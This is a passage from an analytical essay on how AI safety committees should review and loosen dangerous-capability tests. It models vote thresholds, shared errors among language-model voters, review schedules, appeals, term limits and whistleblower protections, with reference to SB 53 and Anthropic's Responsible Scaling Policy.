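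But suppose the test has the opposite fault, because its answers have leaked into models' training data. Harmless models then score 80, and the committee rejects them. Correcting this means loosening the rule. The same committee passes 46% of justified proposals to loosen it when seven votes are required, down from 90% when five are, so *p* falls from 0.5 to about 0.26.

| Reviews | Votes needed to loosen | Mean time to fix a lax test | Mean time to fix a strict test | Chance of a wrongful weakening in ten years |
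|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 5 | 3 years | 3 years | 41% |
| Every year | 5 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 65% |
| Every two years | 7 | 3 years | 6.8 years | 2% |
| Every year | 7 | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 4% |

Yearly reviews that require seven votes to loosen the test look like the best choice for a test of dangerous abilities. Compared with two-year reviews and a simple majority, they fix an overly lax test twice as fast, take only slightly longer to fix an overly strict one, and nearly eliminate wrongful weakening.

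Most of that protection disappears if members make the same mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors among 28 language models, which cast 174,384 votes on questions such as whether a computer program was correct. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means almost identical ones, freely downloadable models from different families averaged about 0.6. If the nine committee members' errors were that similar, Li and Hai's basic model implies that 26% of harmful proposals would pass if five votes were required, and 14% if seven were. Requiring seven votes would roughly halve the risk instead of cutting it by more than 95%. People on a committee might share fewer errors than language models do, or more if they all rely on one briefing.

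Li and Hai also found that asking the same model three times and taking the majority answer was barely better than asking once. A committee that used several copies of one model to check its rule changes would therefore get little extra protection.

A committee can still choose a sensible vote requirement without measuring shared errors. In Li and Hai's tests, about four-fifths of the improvement over simple majority voting came from adjusting the requirement to the relative severity of each mistake, and the rest came from accounting for shared errors.

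Requiring unanimity could backfire. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) cites Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who showed in 1998 that a unanimity rule can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person. A juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who realizes this may take the others' agreement as strong evidence of guilt and ignore their own doubts. Members of a safety committee could reason the same way when voting on whether to loosen a rule.

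### What each device catches

The devices differ in which faults they can catch and in who can turn them to their own advantage.

| Device | Fault it catches | What it misses | Main cost | Who can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher vote to loosen | A proposal to weaken a sound rule | A rule that is already too lax | Strict rules last longer than they should | A minority that opposes every change |
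| Term limits | A rule that members defend because they wrote it | Faults that newcomers don't know enough to see | Lost knowledge | Whoever chooses or renews members |
| Scheduled review | A fault that nobody has complained about | Faults that the reviewers always overlook | Staff time and more chances for dilution | The overseen party, by lobbying reviewers |
| Sunset clause | A rule that nobody will defend | A bad rule that suits those who control renewal | Sound rules can lapse | Anyone who would prefer no rule |
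| External appeal | A rule that harms someone able to appeal | Approvals that nobody has the right to challenge | Delay and reviewers' time | Competitors and rich developers |
| Red-team access | Evidence that doesn't support the committee's conclusion | Whatever the company doesn't show | Money and a risk of leaks | The company, by choosing friendly testers |

Few of these devices would catch the fault in the cyber test directly. New members might be more willing to replace the test, but only if someone told them it no longer worked. A sunset clause would make the committee vote on the test without explaining what was wrong with it. The appeal rate of 0.2 a year is probably too high for this case, because every developer passes the test and has no reason to appeal. It would be realistic only if a public advocate could challenge approvals.

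### How the devices depend on one another

Outside testers can help a committee by raising *p*. If they increase it from 0.5 to 0.8, two-year reviews correct the fault in 1.5 years on average. That is as fast as yearly reviews without the testers, but the chance of a wrongful weakening in ten years stays at 41% instead of rising to 65%.

They can also produce findings well before publication. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements with the February 2026 report 19 days after starting its review and more than six weeks before publishing the review. A committee that received such a list directly could start fixing its test before the review appeared.

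Appeals depend on published reasons, because an outsider can't challenge a test without knowing what it measures and why the committee trusts it. Publication can also make a formal appeal unnecessary. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic clarified both within about five weeks.

SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks, which gives outsiders some reasoning to examine. Developers may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details from what they publish, but they must normally describe and justify the removals. They must also keep the removed information for five years, according to AGORA's copy of the law, so an investigator could later check whether a company had used a claim of secrecy to hide a weak argument.

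Short terms can undo some of the benefit of reviews. Suppose everyone who adopted the cyber test has left the committee and nobody recorded that the test assumed attackers would work alone. The new members might check whether the test runs properly without checking that assumption. If this lowers *p* from 0.5 to 0.3, the mean time to correction with two-year reviews rises from 3 years to 5.7. A one-page record of the assumption could prevent much of this delay.

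A committee could also hold an extra review whenever someone raises a serious doubt. According to the law firm BCLP, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for risk assessments more often than the usual once a year if there is concern that a company's framework is inadequate. But this helps only if the people with doubts are willing to voice them.

The calculation for reviews and appeals assumed that they were independent, but fear weakens both at once. Suppose the company's testers know that models now attack in teams, but they have seen a colleague lose her job after criticising a test. They say nothing to the reviewers, and *p* falls to 0.2. They also stop talking to outsiders, so appeals succeed only once in 20 years on average. Reviews and appeals together then take 6.2 years to correct the fault, instead of 1.9.

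In March 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its anti-retaliation policy that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The testers in this example need an equally safe way to question a rule that everyone is following correctly.
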